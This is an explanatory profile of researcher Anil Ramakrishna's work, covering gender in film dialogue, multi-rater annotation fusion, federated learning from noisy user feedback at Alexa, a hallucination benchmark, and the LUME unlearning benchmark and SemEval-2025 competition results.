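# Anil Ramakrishna: from language research at USC to unlearning at Amazon AGI

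## Doctoral research at the University of Southern California, 2012–2019

Anil Ramakrishna is a machine-learning researcher who works on unlearning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives out specified training data, without retraining it from scratch. *LUME* (2025), an unlearning benchmark by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, describes this data as usually copyrighted, sensitive or private. Ramakrishna led an international competition on unlearning while at Amazon, and had moved to Meta by 2026, according to the list of organisers for an Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) workshop.

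According to Ramakrishna's online CV, Ramakrishna earned an engineering degree in information science in 2010 from a college of Visvesvaraya Technological University in India. Ramakrishna began a master's in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in autumn 2012, finished it in spring 2014 and went straight on to a doctorate there. While working on the doctorate, Ramakrishna also earned a second master's, in electrical engineering, and did a summer internship at Amazon. The doctorate ended in October 2019, and Ramakrishna started a full-time job at Amazon that month.

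Ramakrishna's doctoral adviser was Shrikanth Narayanan, who came to USC from AT&T's research laboratories and directs the university's Signal Analysis and Interpretation Laboratory (SAIL). The laboratory studies speech, language and other signals of human behaviour. Ramakrishna's two main projects there both depended on turning people's impressions into numbers. The first used such numbers, largely without questioning them, to compare characters in films. The second, the dissertation, studied how to get good numbers from people whose impressions differ.

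### Film characters and their words

Researchers who study stereotypes in film have mostly recorded their observations by hand, using a small set of films. Ramakrishna wanted to compare characters computationally, using scripts. *A quantitative analysis of gender differences in movies using psycholinguistic normatives* (Ramakrishna, 2015) was a first attempt, and measured only how masculine or feminine a character's words are. *Linguistic analysis of differences in portrayal of movie characters* (Ramakrishna, Martínez and colleagues, 2017) expanded the analysis to nine measures of language and added race and age. Ramakrishna's co-authors on the 2017 paper were fellow doctoral students Victor Martínez, Nikolaos Malandrakis and Karan Singla, along with Narayanan.

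They downloaded 1,547 screenplays from two websites. After they removed duplicates, 1,434 remained. Of these, 489 were corrupt or empty, which left 945 usable screenplays. A parser extracted each speech with its speaker's name and discarded the scene descriptions.

Four of the nine measures are word scores. Psychologists have had people rate a few thousand words on scales such as valence (how pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (how excited), the age at which people learn the word, and gender ladenness (how masculine or feminine). Most words in a screenplay have no such rating. To fill the gap the team used a method from Malandrakis and Narayanan (2015), in *Therapy language analysis using automatically generated psycholinguistic norms*, which extends the scores from the rated seed words to any other word w:

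r(w) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · sim(w, sᵢ)

The sᵢ are 10,000 common reference words, and sim(w, sᵢ) measures how similar the words around w and sᵢ are in a large collection of web text. Linear regression fits the weights θ to human ratings of the seed words. The formula can then give unrated words a score between −1 and 1. In cross-validation, the formula's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for valence, 0.86 for age of learning, 0.8 for gender ladenness and 0.7 for arousal. The team scored dialogue by averaging the scores of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The other five measures, from a standard word-counting program, are the shares of words about achievement, religion, death and sex, and of swear words.

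For each film, the team also built a network of its characters, linking two if one speaks directly after the other in at least one scene. A character's degree centrality reflects how many others they are linked to, and their betweenness centrality reflects how many shortest paths between other characters pass through them. The team used both as proxies for a character's importance to the plot.

Of the 6,907 characters whose gender, race and age the team could establish, 2,008 (29%) were female, and they had 29% of the dialogue. In films with female writers, 41.2% of characters were female (249 of 605), compared with 27.6% in films with male writers (1,541 of 5,581). The figures were 39.3% for female directors and 28.4% for male directors. The casting director's gender made no detectable difference.

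The team put the odds of the writer gap arising by chance at below one in ten billion. That is probably too confident, because the test treats every character as an independent observation even though all the characters in a script come from the same writer or writers. The figures also don't show whether women write more female parts or studios hire women for films that already have them. Still, the gap is large, at nearly 14 percentage points.

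The differences in language were much smaller. Six of the nine measures differed between male and female characters at the usual level of significance, but with thousands of characters even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Median valence, for example, was 0.242 for female characters and 0.228 for male ones, on a scale two units long. Swearing was the exception, with a median for male characters more than double that for female ones. Male characters also used more words about death and, by a narrow margin, achievement. Actresses tended to be younger than actors, with the peak of their age distribution at least five years lower in most racial groups.

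Male characters scored higher on both kinds of centrality, which the team used to measure importance to the plot, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the team split the films by genre, only horror showed a significant gap, with female characters having more connections than male ones. Earlier research suggests this is because horror films give women prominence as victims.

In USC's press release, *How Central are Female Characters to a Movie?*, Blumenthal (2017) wrote that in the majority of films female roles "are not central to the plot", which the non-significant result does not support. Blumenthal also gave the size of the corpus as "over 53,000 dialogues", but the paper's own table lists 530,608. The release's separate counts for men and women are also about a tenth of those in the table, so somebody probably dropped a digit. Women and Hollywood, a site that covers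 women in the film industry, repeated the smaller number and the release's statement that female representation was 50 percent higher with women in the writers' room. That statement is correct as a ratio (41.2 is about one and a half times 27.6), but a reader could mistake it for a difference of 50 percentage points.

In the release, Blumenthal quoted Ramakrishna as saying that writers, knowingly or not, follow "established norms about gender" when they choose their words. Ramakrishna added that gender would ideally be incidental and wouldn't affect how a film presents its actors or what lines it gives them. The study's results are consistent with this view of writers but don't test it, because word scores describe the finished dialogue and don't show how a writer arrived at it.

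The method has weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledged. A classifier predicted the gender of cast and crew from their names, using only two categories, and the researchers corrected bad matches by hand. They left nearly 100 films out of the comparison of writers and directors because they could not establish the crew's gender. Many of the screenplays are drafts, and characters change name and sometimes gender before filming. The ages are those of the actors, not the characters.

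Race was even harder to determine. The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to assign a racial category to each of nearly 2,000 minor actors. Two workers categorized each actor, and they disagreed in nearly 400 cases. Ramakrishna later wrote in his dissertation that people can often identify race and gender from an image without ambiguity, in contrast to emotion. The workers' disagreement on roughly one in five actors suggests that this contrast is a matter of degree.

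### Raters who disagree

Ramakrishna (2019), in *Computational Models for Multidimensional Annotations of Affect*, addressed the problem of rating affect, a broad term for emotion, mood and feeling. To train a program to recognise affect, a researcher needs examples labelled with the right answer, but for emotion there may be no right answer, because the same picture can move one person and not another.

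To identify humour in recordings of psychotherapy, Ramakrishna used laughter as a stand-in for the correct labels, counting a remark as funny if client and therapist both laughed. A neural network trained on those labels beat a standard baseline. The same approach failed on television sitcoms, where human raters' judgments of which lines were jokes did not match the laugh track.

The alternative is to ask many people and combine their ratings into one estimate. Annotation fusion does this while allowing for each rater's habits and errors, whereas a plain average gives careless and careful raters equal weight. Statisticians have had better tools than averaging since at least 1979, when A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's pattern of mistakes along with the true answers.

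Most of those tools handle one quality at a time, but people who rate emotion usually rate several together. Ramakrishna argued that the ratings are then linked, for two reasons. The qualities may occur together in the material, as when the exciting scenes in a film are also the unpleasant ones. Or a rater may be unsure what "arousal" means and let valence influence that rating. In four widely used collections of emotion ratings, Ramakrishna found correlations between the qualities in almost every case, and their strength varied from one rater to the next. A method that handles each quality separately discards this information.

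### The first model: additive noise

Ramakrishna first tried to use the information in *An Expectation Maximization Approach to Joint Modeling of Multidimensional Ratings* (Ramakrishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper that became a chapter of the dissertation. Rahul Gupta, who finished a USC doctorate that year, had already built a similar model for ratings that change over time. The new model assumes that each clip has a hidden true value on every quality, which a linear formula predicts from measurable features of the sound. Each rater's score is that true value plus random noise. The average of the noise captures a rater who always scores high, and its covariance captures errors that tend to occur together across qualities.

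The test used 244 audio clips, each about half a minute long, from a study in which children with autism imitated emotional expressions. Fifteen workers from a pool of 124 on Mechanical Turk scored each clip from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Since nobody can observe the true expressiveness of a child's voice, Ramakrishna checked how well the model predicted the workers' ratings. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

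| Quality | Separate model for each rater (baseline) | Raters together, qualities separate | Raters together, qualities joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | 11.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Naturalness | 10.25 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Goodness of pronunciation | 13.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Engagement | 13.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The baseline is very poor, so the drop from 11.00 to 0.82 is less impressive than it looks. Answering 3 every time on the scale from 1 to 5 would give a squared error of at most 4. The baseline did worse because it fitted a separate formula with 474 sound features to each worker, and some workers had rated only two clips. The relevant comparison for Ramakrishna's argument is between the last two columns, where joint modelling does better on three of the four qualities, by small margins.

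Another variant predicts a worker's rating on one quality from the same worker's ratings on the other three, so that a researcher could ask fewer questions. It did badly when all the workers were included, with an error of 26.08 on pronunciation. Once Ramakrishna dropped the workers who had rated only a few clips, it did better than every other version.

### The matrix model

Additive noise cannot describe a rater whose error on one quality grows with the true level of another. For that Ramakrishna replaced the simple addition with a matrix, in the central chapter of the dissertation and then in a journal article, Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*. For rater k,

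rating = F_k × hidden true value + noise

where F_k is a grid of weights particular to that rater. Suppose the qualities are valence and arousal, in that order, and a rater has F_k = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]. The top row means that the valence rating is the true valence plus half the true arousal. The bottom row means that the arousal rating is accurate. A clip with a true value of (0.4, 0.6) then gets, noise aside, a valence rating of 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and an arousal rating of 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the rater reports (0.7, 0.6). This person overstates valence by 0.3. On a calmer clip, with a true arousal of 0.2, the overstatement would shrink to 0.1, and no fixed offset can reproduce that.

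The researcher could recover the true valence of 0.4 by subtracting half of 0.6 from 0.7 if the matrix were known, or work out the matrix by ordinary regression if the true values were known. At the start neither is known, so expectation maximisation, a standard statistical procedure from the 1970s, estimates them in turn. It starts with a rough estimate of the true values, here the average of the ratings for each item. Treating that estimate as correct, it fits each rater's matrix and noise level, along with a formula that predicts the true values from the features of the item. It then treats those fitted quantities as correct and computes a better estimate of the true values, giving more weight to the more consistent raters. Ramakrishna repeated these two steps until the fit to the ratings improved by less than 0.001% in a round.

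In every test Ramakrishna compared this joint model with the same model run on each quality separately. On artificial data, with simulated raters who mixed the qualities, the joint model was clearly more accurate, as expected, since the data came from its own equations. A better test used images whose true colour saturation and brightness Ramakrishna had set, and which Mechanical Turk workers then rated. People tend to see a more saturated colour as brighter, so the two ratings should be linked. The joint model recovered saturation better, but the separate model did better on brightness, which makes sense if brightness has little effect on how people see saturation.

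The results on real emotion data were mixed. Mechanical Turk workers had rated news headlines on seven dimensions, and Ramakrishna compared the combined ratings with those of trained annotators. The joint model came closer on anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness, but did worse on surprise and valence. On each of the two accuracy measures, the dissertation's charts mark only one of the seven differences as statistically significant.

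A second version of the model handles ratings that people give continuously while a film plays. Viewers react late, so each rater's matrix becomes a filter that uses the last several moments as well as the present one. On half-hour segments from 12 Academy Award-winning films, the joint model estimated arousal considerably better than the separate one, but valence worse. In the dissertation, Ramakrishna suggested that information about valence was helping with arousal, but in the journal article, Ramakrishna and colleagues wrote that fitting both together probably reduces overfitting. The reference ratings came from a single expert, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

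Ramakrishna acknowledged that the model also has a mathematical weakness. The ratings alone cannot determine the scale of the hidden values, because doubling all those values and halving all the matrices leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. The procedure can also swap two qualities, labelling valence as arousal. Ramakrishna corrected the swaps by hand and left a proper remedy, some added constraint on the matrices, to later work.

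### From words to sentences

The last experiments in the dissertation return to the word scores of the film study. Ramakrishna had averaged the scores of single words in the screenplays, but now wrote that this may be an inaccurate way to score a sentence. The dissertation's example is "I'm happy to know that the earthquakes are behind us". "Happy" and "earthquake" both have extreme scores on dominance, the scale that runs from submissive to in control, and it is hard to say what score the whole sentence should get.

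Ramakrishna proposed learning each rater's matrix from single words, which are easy to rate, and assuming that the same person mixes the qualities in the same way when rating sentences. A person's ratings of a sentence on two qualities then help estimate the third. Mechanical Turk workers rated 200 words for valence, arousal and dominance, and Ramakrishna invited 21 of them back to rate 100 sentences that already had expert ratings.

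The method outperformed the word averages and other simple combinations of word scores on valence and arousal. It had a considerable advantage, since only it used human ratings of the sentence itself. It did poorly on dominance. Ramakrishna looked into why and found that even the best workers agreed very little with the experts, possibly because the two groups understood the word "dominance" differently.

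## Privacy and reliability research at Alexa AI, 2018–2023

Ramakrishna first worked at Amazon as an intern in Boston, from May to August 2018. According to Ramakrishna's CV, the project developed a way to combine models for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, where privacy limited training on shared data. Combining models can help because each one learns from its own data, so the data doesn't have to be pooled. Ramakrishna started a permanent job at Alexa AI in Los Angeles in October 2019, working on learning from less data (again for privacy), on models whose workings people can interpret, and on reducing errors.

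All of this research concerned natural language understanding, the second stage in handling a spoken request. In the first stage, speech recognition turns the audio into one or more possible strings of text, so a question about the weather might begin with "what" or "watt" (Amazon, 2023). The second stage works out what the text means. For a request to "play music by" an artist, it has to identify the general area (music), the intent (to play something) and the artist's name.

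These models constantly need new examples of real requests, because people start asking for new singers and events. Usually, a person has to review a request and record the right interpretation before a model can learn from it, so a stranger hears or reads what a customer said at home. In an interview that Amazon published, Manoj Sindhwani of the Alexa team said the company was trying to rely less on manual review, and named federated learning as one alternative.

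### Reactions in place of labels

Federated learning trains a shared model on users' devices so that the raw data never leaves them. A server sends the current model to every device, each device trains its copy on the data it holds, and the server averages the copies into a new shared model. Training normally needs labels, but nobody has labelled the requests on a customer's device. Most earlier studies avoided this problem by spreading an already labelled dataset over simulated devices.

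Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, proposed using users' reactions instead. Rahul Sharma of USC and Ramakrishna were joint first authors. In their example, a user asks for "Bohemian Rhapsody". If the user lets the song play, the assistant probably understood the request, and if the user interrupts and asks again, it probably didn't. Amazon has said that Alexa already uses interruptions and rephrased requests as feedback.

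The method starts from a weak "seed" model, trained centrally on a few labelled examples. On each device this model predicts a label for each item, and the user approves or rejects the prediction. After an approval, the device treats the predicted label as correct and trains on it. A rejection is harder to use, because it rules out one label without supplying the right one. For these cases the team adapted an existing formula:

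P(wrong label is d) = Σ q(c,d) · P(true label is c), summed over every c other than d

Here q(c,d) is the chance that an item whose true label is c gets the wrong label d. The team estimated it from the seed model's mistakes on a separate labelled set. Training then raises the left-hand side of the formula for the label the user rejected. If the seed model often mistakes articles on motorcycles for articles on cars, a user's rejection of "cars" moves probability mostly towards "motorcycles" and very little towards unrelated topics. Approvals carry more weight at the start of training, and rejections gain weight as it goes on.

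### Simulating unreliable users

People sometimes let the wrong song play or change their minds about the right one, so the team described each user with two probabilities, γ (the chance of approving a correct prediction) and δ (the chance of rejecting a wrong one). This is much simpler than the dissertation's matrix for each rater, but it serves the same purpose.

To find realistic values for γ and δ, the researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge a seed model's predictions on two public datasets. One contains positive and negative phrases from film reviews, and the other has about 18,000 news articles in 20 topics, some of which overlap. On the reviews, γ averaged 0.76 and δ 0.70. On the news articles, γ was 0.79 but δ was only 0.55, so workers missed or skipped nearly half of the wrong predictions.

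Even feedback this poor contains information. Of 100 predictions the seed model makes about news articles, roughly 60 would be correct. Users would approve about 47 of those and 18 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 72% of the approved predictions would be correct, compared with 60% overall.

The simulated users probably gave slightly worse feedback than the workers. Workers could answer "I don't know", and the team counted those answers against them when estimating γ and δ. The simulation has no such option, so it turns every "I don't know" into wrong feedback. But the workers were paid, had strong records on the site and were answering a direct question, whereas somebody who shouts over a song gives a much less clear signal.

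The experiments used 1% of the training data for the seed model and divided 79% among 15 simulated devices. The table gives the percentage of items that each model classified correctly.

| Training of the model | News articles (20 topics) | Film reviews (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model only | 59.14 | 77.37 |
| Its own predictions, no feedback | 60.79 | 77.26 |
| Realistic approvals only | 62.10 | 79.79 |
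| Realistic approvals and rejections | 65.01 | 85.17 |
| The same, with noise-robust losses | 65.13 | 85.39 |
| Perfect approvals and rejections | 75.13 | 88.58 |
| True labels on every device | 82.12 | 89.12 |

Realistic feedback closed about two-thirds of the gap between self-training and full labels on the film reviews, but only a fifth of it on the news articles. Most of the difference comes from the number of classes. Rejecting "positive" for a film review means the label must be "negative", while rejecting one of the 20 news topics leaves 19 possibilities. A voice assistant has many possible intents, so the news result is probably a better guide to how the method would perform on Alexa.

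The comparison also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The team used the remaining 20% of the data, a validation set with true labels, to choose settings and estimate the formula's error rates. A company with that many labelled examples could train its seed model on them, and that model would presumably start from a higher score than one trained on 1%.

### Noise-robust losses

A loss is the penalty that a model is trained to reduce. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is largest where the model gives the label a very low probability. This is useful when the labels are right, but it also gives wrong labels a strong influence on training. Sharma and Ramakrishna's team replaced it with a combination of two losses from earlier research. Normalised cross-entropy divides the usual penalty by the sum of the penalties for all possible labels, which keeps any single item from dominating.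 Reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the prediction in the formula, and the team gave it twice the weight of normalised cross-entropy.

With realistic noise, this added only 0.12 percentage points on the news articles and 0.22 on the reviews. It helped far more when every simulated user deliberately gave wrong feedback, raising accuracy on the news articles from 25.19% to 42.26%. But the seed model had scored 59.14% before this training, so in that case it would be best to ignore the feedback. Sharma and colleagues recommended the robust losses unless the feedback is known to be very clean, in which case they lower accuracy by about a percentage point.

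User feedback carries no information when γ and δ add up to 1, because a user then approves wrong predictions exactly as often as correct ones. The team's trials fit this well. Accuracy ended within about a point and a half of the seed model's in every combination they tried that added up to 1, and 6 to 8 points above it when both values were 0.7. When users approved everything, which is the same as giving no feedback, accuracy was almost exactly what self-training had produced.

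The team suggested, but did not try, giving more weight to devices with reliable users when the server averages the models, much as annotation fusion gives more weight to reliable raters.

### What the method protects

The method keeps requests on the device and removes the need for a person to label them, but it does not make the shared model private. Devices still send updated models to the server, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had shown such updates can leak information about the data used to train them. The experiments did not include any of the existing defences against this.

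Getting the full privacy benefit of federated training would also have required running the models that interpret requests on the device. Echo speakers sent their recordings to Amazon's cloud for interpretation, and federated training adds little privacy if the company receives the request anyway. The team left deployment to future work. The following year, Google researchers tried a related idea for speech recognition. *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used federated learning on users' corrections to transcribed speech, which are more useful than rejections because they include the right answer.

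### Two patents

Ramakrishna is also an inventor on two Amazon patents about the same problem. *Spoken language understanding models* (Kumar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023; US patent 11574637, filed in September 2020) describes a system that requests spoken examples from users when Alexa-like models give an undesired response. The system works out what labelled data would help, picks users who might supply it, and asks a user's device to request an example. The device labels the recording, updates its own models and sends back the updated model data. Because the system requested the example, the right label is presumably fairly predictable, which avoids the guesswork of interpreting an interruption.

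The other patent, *Machine learning model updating* (US 11978438, 2024), is by Ramakrishna, Rahul Gupta, Yuval Merhav, Zefei Li and Heather Brooke Spetalnick. It claims a method in which one model interprets a request and a second model selects how to train the first on it. If the system can assign the request an intent, it uses incremental learning, a small update based on the first model's own output. If the user reacted to the response, it uses that reaction as a weak label. If it can't assign an intent, it can use unsupervised training, which needs no labels.

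In all three of the patent's independent claims, the system then deletes the request. The inventors describe doing all this within about a day, so the company holds the data for less time and fewer people need to see it. This protects privacy less than federated learning does, since the request can still go to the company's servers. Deleting a request also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it, which is the problem unlearning addresses. The patents don't establish that Alexa ever used either system.

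### Rahul Gupta and the workshops

Gupta, whose USC model of ratings over time Ramakrishna had built on, is an inventor on both patents and the last author of the federated learning paper, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher. Gupta connects the doctoral research to more of the work at Amazon than any other co-author does. Nine of the 13 recent papers on Ramakrishna's CV, from the 2020 article on annotation fusion to the unlearning work of 2025, list Gupta as a co-author, five of them as last author.

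While at Alexa, Ramakrishna also began organising scientific meetings on privacy, fairness and related concerns. The first was the 2021 Workshop on Trustworthy NLP (natural language processing), at the annual conference of the ACL's North American chapter. Two meetings on trustworthy speech processing followed at speech conferences: a special session at Interspeech in 2022 and a workshop at ICASSP in 2024. In 2025, Ramakrishna helped to organise the Trustworthy NLP workshop again and was an ethics chair for EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

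### INVITE and the move to Amazon AGI

In July 2023 Ramakrishna became a senior applied scientist in the Responsible AI team of Amazon's AGI Foundations organisation, which works on large language models. *INVITE* (Ramakrishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a paper still under the Alexa AI name, tests these models for hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts with confidence. It uses questions that have no valid answer, such as asking for the date of a marriage that never happened. A good model should point out the false assumption or decline to answer.

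The team argued mainly against fixed test sets. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including published tests, so a model's score can rise because it has memorised the answers. A model that learns the right answer to one question may also go on inventing answers to others. INVITE therefore generates new questions each time.

The facts come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Jens Lehmann, one of the paper's four authors, was also the lead author of a 2015 paper on DBpedia. The program picks a true fact, say that person A married person B, and replaces A or B with somebody from another marriage. If the new pair also appears in the database, it tries again. Otherwise it puts the names into a question template, such as "When did A marry B?" Mechanical Turk workers wrote more than 300 templates, and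 the researchers refined some of them. The program also changes dates in existing trivia questions to impossible ones, such as March 32nd, or to random years from 2025 to 2100, though questions about 2025 and 2026 can now have real answers.

The researchers put 100 questions to each of six models and checked the responses by hand.

| Model | Responses with invented facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 83% |
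| GPT-J (6 billion) | 82% |
| Open-LLaMA (7 billion) | 88% |
| RedPajama (7 billion) | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 6% |

GPT-4's errors included a wedding date of 1920 for Edmund Blampied and Pamela Lincoln, a couple the program had made up. The gap between OpenAI's two models and the four open ones is far too large to be chance, but 100 questions are too few to rank the open models. Ramakrishna and colleagues also counted empty and garbled responses as free of hallucination, and the test included no valid questions, so a model that refused to answer anything would have scored a perfect 0%.

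Checking by hand is slow, so the team tried several automatic scores that compare a response with a reference answer. None matched the human judgments reliably. AlignScore, one of the better ones, correctly put GPT-4 first, but it rated Open-LLaMA the best of the open models, although human judges had rated it the worst.

The percentages are now only of historical interest because all six models are long out of date. Other researchers have since taken up the idea of fresh questions, including in *HalluLens* (2025), which also generates new test sets to guard against leaks into training data. Tests have also become harder. INVITE asks single questions about two names, while *HalluHard* (2026) uses conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, in which a language model asks the follow-up questions.

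## The unlearning benchmark and the SemEval-2025 competition

At Amazon AGI, Ramakrishna turned to unlearning. Ramakrishna's CV lists it first among the research topics of the Responsible AI job, ahead of data curation, alignment, factuality and evaluation. Neither the CV nor Ramakrishna's homepage gives a reason, but the interest may have grown out of the privacy work at Alexa.

In the first version of the LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues explained why unlearning might be useful. They cited the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to erase their data, and copyright lawsuits such as the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. A company could remove the text from its training data and retrain the model, but doing so after every request would be far too expensive.

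They also mentioned misinformation and toxic content, which LUME doesn't test. Ramakrishna separately co-authored a paper on toxic text, *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Ramakrishna is also an inventor on a related patent document, *Systems and methods for updating large language models* (Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), which describes stopping unwanted responses by editing only the layer of a model most responsible for them.

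Ramakrishna and eight co-authors from Amazon and four universities built LUME for the 2025 edition of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which research teams work on shared language-processing tasks. Rahul Gupta was again the last author.

### Building LUME

The benchmark has 1,387 documents of three kinds. About half are in the forget set, which a model should unlearn, and the rest are in the retain set, which it should keep.

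| Documents | Forget set | Retain set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented short stories | 199 | 194 | 393 |
| Invented biographies with personal data | 203 | 202 | 405 |
| Real biographies from Wikipedia | 295 | 294 | 589 |

The team used Mixtral, an open language model, to write the stories, each 150 to 200 words long. They gave it a random genre, up to four random character names and a random city. For fantasy stories, the city came from a Dungeons & Dragons town generator. Two authors read each story and removed those too similar to earlier ones.

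Mixtral also wrote the invented biographies from random personal details. Each person has a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a Social Security number. The home address combines a street in one US state with a city in another, and the Social Security number begins with 900, so it cannot belong to a real person.

Earlier tests used famous books. MUSE, for example, tests whether a model can forget *Harry Potter*, but a model can learn about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and social media, not just the novels. If it can still name Harry's school after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned the name elsewhere. Mixtral's newly generated stories avoid this problem because they appear nowhere else. The Wikipedia biographies, which the team included to test unlearning on real text, still have it.

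The team then trained 7-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model with published training data, on all the documents until both had memorised them. For comparison, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the retain set alone. This model shows what successful unlearning should look like, because it never had the extra training on the forget set.

### Scoring

Two of the tests measure memorization. The first checks for regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data when given the start of it. The program cuts each document at a random point in its second half, gives the model everything before the cut, and uses ROUGE-L to compare the continuation with the original. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

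The second test consists of factual questions whose answers must match exactly. The team used Mixtral to write one question for each story and Wikipedia biography, and kept a question only if three language models could all answer it when given the document. Each invented person has five questions, one for each personal detail.

Three kinds of document, two tests and two sets give 12 scores. The program subtracts each forget-set score from 1, so that higher is always better. The "task aggregate" is the harmonic mean of the 12, which a single bad score pulls down much more than it would an ordinary average. A method that erases the model's knowledge of the retain set therefore gets close to 0, however well it forgets the forget set.

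A model can stop reciting a text and still show signs of having seen it. To look for these, the organisers used a membership inference attack (MIA), a test that tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The attack compares how well the model predicts Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with how well it predicts similar biographies left out of the extra training. Its success rate, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random forget-set biography as more familiar than a random one from the other group. An AUC of 1 means the attack always succeeds, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The organisers converted it into a score:

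MIA score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

An AUC of 0.5 gives a perfect score of 1. An AUC of either 1 or 0 gives a score of 0, which makes sense because an attacker who is always wrong can reverse their answers.

The last measure, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects that checks whether the model keeps its general ability after unlearning. The final score is the plain average of the task aggregate, the MIA score and MMLU.

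General ability has little effect on this average. The larger OLMo model scored 0.494 on MMLU before unlearning, and guessing among four options gives about 0.25. A drop to that level would lower the final score by only 0.08, while the MIA score can change it by 0.33. A method with perfect forgetting and no damage would score 0.831 rather than 1, because the model's MMLU score would still be 0.494.

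### Four baseline methods

The organisers tried four existing methods, all of which continue training the model with a new loss. Below, L is the usual cross-entropy loss, F is the forget set and R is the retain set. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) lists the methods' scores on the larger model.

| Method | Loss to minimise | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
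| Gradient ascent | −L(F) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| KL regularisation | −L(F) + KL(R) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| Negative preference optimisation | (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over F | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the model less and less likely to produce the forget set. Its loss, −L(F), has no lower limit. Cutting a word's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss by as much as the earlier cut from 1 to 1 in 100, so training keeps changing the parameters long after the model can no longer reproduce the text. The model uses the same parameters for all other language, so these changes damage its other output too. After ten passes through the data, the model answered questions with a row of question marks.

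Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set. This made the model recover some of the retained documents late in training, but it still ended up producing question marks. The AUC also fell below 0.5 after the seventh pass, meaning the forget-set biographies had become suspiciously unlikely. KL regularisation penalises the model when its predictions on the retain set move away from those of the original model. With this method, the model collapsed in much the same way as with gradient ascent.

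Negative preference optimisation pushes the model less strongly to forget a text as that text becomes less likely. Its loss compares the probability the model now gives a forget-set text with the probability it gave originally, and a setting called β controls how quickly the pressure fades. With β at 1, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.19 when the text is ten times less likely and can never go below zero. This fading pressure preserved most of the model's general ability, but the forgetting was poor. The model often gave empty answers, yet in one published example it still correctly named the Austrian painter Karl Sterrer, whom it was supposed to forget. The model's MIA score of 0.080 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

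The organisers copied their settings from earlier benchmarks and used the same ones for both sizes of model. These were too aggressive for the larger model and had hardly any effect on the smaller one, so different settings might have produced better baselines.

Ramakrishna and colleagues later tested a fifth approach, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small second model to memorise the forget set. To answer each question, the system subtracts the small model's predictions from the large one's. This did not reduce general ability, but anyone with access to the large model can still detect the forget set in it.

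### Running other people's code

In most competitions of this kind, entrants submit a finished model and the organisers test it on private data. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) explained in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* that this wouldn't work for unlearning, because a method needs access to the text it has to remove. An entrant with the private forget and retain sets could train a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone and get an excellent score without unlearning anything.

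Teams therefore developed their methods on public data released in September 2024 and submitted their code. The organisers ran it on the private sets, using a machine with eight graphics processors, and discarded runs that took too long. Each team could enter up to five versions, and the best one counted. The organisers received more than 100 submissions and give the number of teams as 24 in one place and 26 in another.

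This prevented cheating but created a lot of work for the organisers. Several entrants had no access to a machine with more than one processor, so the organisers had to modify the submitted code by hand before it would run. A bug also made one team's program stop early on the larger model. After fixing it, the team came third on the smaller model.

Running the code on unseen data also made the competition harder. The private dataset was about twice the size of the public one, according to Agrawal and Huang, so settings that worked well in teams' own tests could perform very badly on it.

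### The results

These are the scores on the larger model:

| Team | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

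AILS-NTUA's final score was 0.706, the average of 0.827, 0.847 and 0.443. The team used gradient difference with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. It worked through the forget set in chunks, mixing each with a larger sample of the retain set.

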